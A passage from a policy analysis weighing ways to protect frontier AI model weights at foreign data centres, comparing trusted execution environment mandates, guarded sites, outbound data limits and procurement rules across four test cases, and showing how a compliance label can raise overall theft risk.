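The alternatives differ in which attackers they stop at a foreign site:

| Measure | Malicious administrator | Operator with physical access | Host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best weights at home | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guarded site run by a trusted company | Partly | Yes, because the lab trusts the operator | No |
| Limit on outgoing data | Only if he can't change it | No | No |
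| TEE on current servers | Mostly | No | No |

Keeping weights in the lab's own country is the only measure that works against the host state, and it needs no new hardware. The lab still has to defend its own buildings, and it loses customers who can't send their data abroad. It can offer those customers a smaller model hosted in their own country, since its theft would do less damage. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers TEE-based governance practical now for smaller and distilled models, but says that frontier models first need TEE protection to extend reliably to GPUs.

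*Guarded facilities* can use long-established methods, of which OpenAI mentions constant monitoring, bans on bringing storage devices in or out, and rules against working alone. OpenAI also wants research into remote switches that would cut off a data centre or wipe its data after a break-in. If the company in charge is honest, these measures make a TEE much more useful, because they keep interposers away from the servers.

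*A limit on outgoing data* is cheap, but a busy service may exceed any limit strict enough to matter. A model that sends 1,000 two-kilobyte answers per second sends 2 megabytes per second, about 30 times the rate in the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule. A thief using the same connection could copy a 1-terabyte model in six days. The operator would therefore need a program that checks the content of each answer, and someone other than the operator would have to control that program.

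Procurement and certification could get TEEs adopted without a general law. A government that buys AI services, or helps to finance exports, could make attestation a condition of its contracts. This would create the demand that Google's representative said was missing, and the government could drop the condition quickly if the hardware failed. The condition wouldn't bind a lab that sells only to private customers.

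Voluntary certification can apply more widely, but its requirements are weaker. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is meant to contribute to a global standard for basic AI security. Companies might adopt such a standard because customers ask for it, as they have with other security certificates. But a basic standard is unlikely to require defenses against a host state with an electronics laboratory.

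Procurement rules would probably achieve much of what a feature rule could, at lower cost. They would be a weaker substitute for a weights rule, because the harm to outsiders remains even when neither the lab nor its customer wants to pay for protection.

### Four test cases

The four forms of the requirement have very different effects on who can get the weights:

| Case | Feature rule | Activation rule | Weights rule | Testing rule |
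|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud company in an allied country | Excludes some of its chips | Some protection | Stops most malicious administrators | Better evidence |
| Local data centre running a US lab's model | No change alone | No change unless the lab checks | Stops attackers who can't touch the machine | Keeps the weights out for now |
| Smuggled chips | No change | No change | Denies them the lab's keys | No change |
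| Open-weight model | No change | Slower service | No secret to protect | No change |

Suppose a US lab rents servers at a US cloud company's site in an allied country, such as an Amazon data center in Germany. Amazon has a reputation to lose and guards its own building, so the main dangers are a remote intruder and a dishonest employee. A rule requiring the lab to run its best model only on servers with TEEs would help against both, because anyone who used administrator access to copy a server's memory would get ciphertext.

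The rule would make the most difference if the lab currently uses a chip that lacks a TEE, as Trainium appears to. The lab would then have to move to NVIDIA GPUs or wait for Amazon to add the feature. If the lab already uses attested GPUs, the rule would change only the paperwork. So a mandate works best technically at the kind of site where the market is most likely to provide the protection without one.

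Now suppose a US lab's model runs in a data centre owned by a local company with close ties to its government. A feature rule alone achieves nothing, because the operator can leave confidential mode off. A weights rule forces the lab to demand attestation, which protects the weights from outside hackers and from employees without access to the hardware. But if the company itself wants the weights, it can fit an interposer to one of its servers and forge the evidence that the lab's key service checks.

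Under a strict testing rule, no current server that relies on Intel's or AMD's TEE should pass, because neither company claims to stop physical attacks. The lab would have to keep its best weights out of that building until better hardware existed. In practice, the strictest form of the mandate amounts to a ban on sending frontier weights to operators the lab doesn't trust, which a government could impose without waiting for a test standard.

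Someone who buys 500 smuggled GPUs doesn't need confidential mode. In ordinary mode, the buyer can train a model, run one that is free to download, or run a US lab's weights stolen from somewhere else.

A weights rule stops the lab from releasing keys to smuggled chips, provided the key service accepts only listed chips and nobody has extracted a listed chip's key. But a smuggler is unlikely to request the keys, and the exporter still wouldn't know where its chips are. CNAS pointed out in 2024 that neither exporters nor Commerce had a reliable way of telling who held a chip after export. A feature rule might help indirectly, because the signed identity used for attestation can support a location check, but requiring the location check itself would be simpler. O'Gara and colleagues treat location verification and expiring licences as separate mechanisms, and say that both need strong protection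 against tampering.

Suppose a hospital in Brazil downloads an open-weight model. It may want a TEE to protect its patients' records from the cloud company, but the model's weights are already public, so they don't need protection from theft. A rule requiring TEE activation would slow the hospital's service without making AI models more secure.

If the hospital trains the model further on its own records, the new weights are secret and could reveal something about the patients. The AI Diffusion Rule did not control most models of this kind. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, a private model built on published weights was exempt if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher. A mandate could copy this exemption and let the hospital decide whether its own data justifies a TEE.

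In all four cases, a feature rule protects the weights only if somebody also checks that the feature is in use. The weights rule helps in the first two cases, and it places the duty on the lab, which controls the keys.

### When a compliance label makes theft more likely

Even if TEEs lower the risk at every site, they can raise the total risk if a lab responds by using sites it would otherwise have avoided.

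Suppose a lab runs its model at five sites abroad, all belonging to companies it trusts, and each has an independent 1 percent chance per year of losing the weights. The chance of at least one theft is:

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9 percent

The government then introduces a label for servers with an approved TEE. The TEE halves the risk at the five sites, to 0.5 percent each. Because the label is reassuring, the lab also sends the weights to ten locally owned data centres. Without a TEE, each of those would have had a 6 percent risk, which the TEE also halves. The chance of at least one theft is now:

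1 − 0.995⁵ × 0.97¹⁰ = 28 percent

Theft became nearly six times as likely even though the TEE worked as well as assumed everywhere. If the lab knows these figures, it may decide that the new customers are worth the risk, although outsiders would bear much of the harm. But the label may lead the lab to believe, wrongly, that there is almost no risk.

This is possible, but no lab is publicly known to have made that mistake. Labs employ people who read the research on broken TEEs, and OpenAI warned in 2024 that confidential GPUs were unlikely to be flawless. Officials, investors and smaller AI companies are more likely to trust a label, much as RAND's web guide repeated a vendor's slogan about enclaves. A Commerce official who followed Jang's recommendation on state actors would assume the hardware provides a protection that its makers don't promise.

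A security certificate can also remain valid after researchers publish an attack that makes it wrong. Gloria Z argues that machines with old firmware should count as insecure as soon as someone discovers a flaw and fixes it.

A government could reduce these problems by having the label list the attackers a system has withstood in tests. A current server might qualify as "tested against remote intruders and administrators", with a separate line stating that it does not resist an operator with physical access. The label should also expire after a fixed period, or sooner if a serious attack appears.

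The government should also not treat the label as permission to send weights anywhere. A rule on weights could require attestation without treating it as sufficient. The lab would still have to explain why it trusts the people who can open the server, and do so again if the building changed owners.
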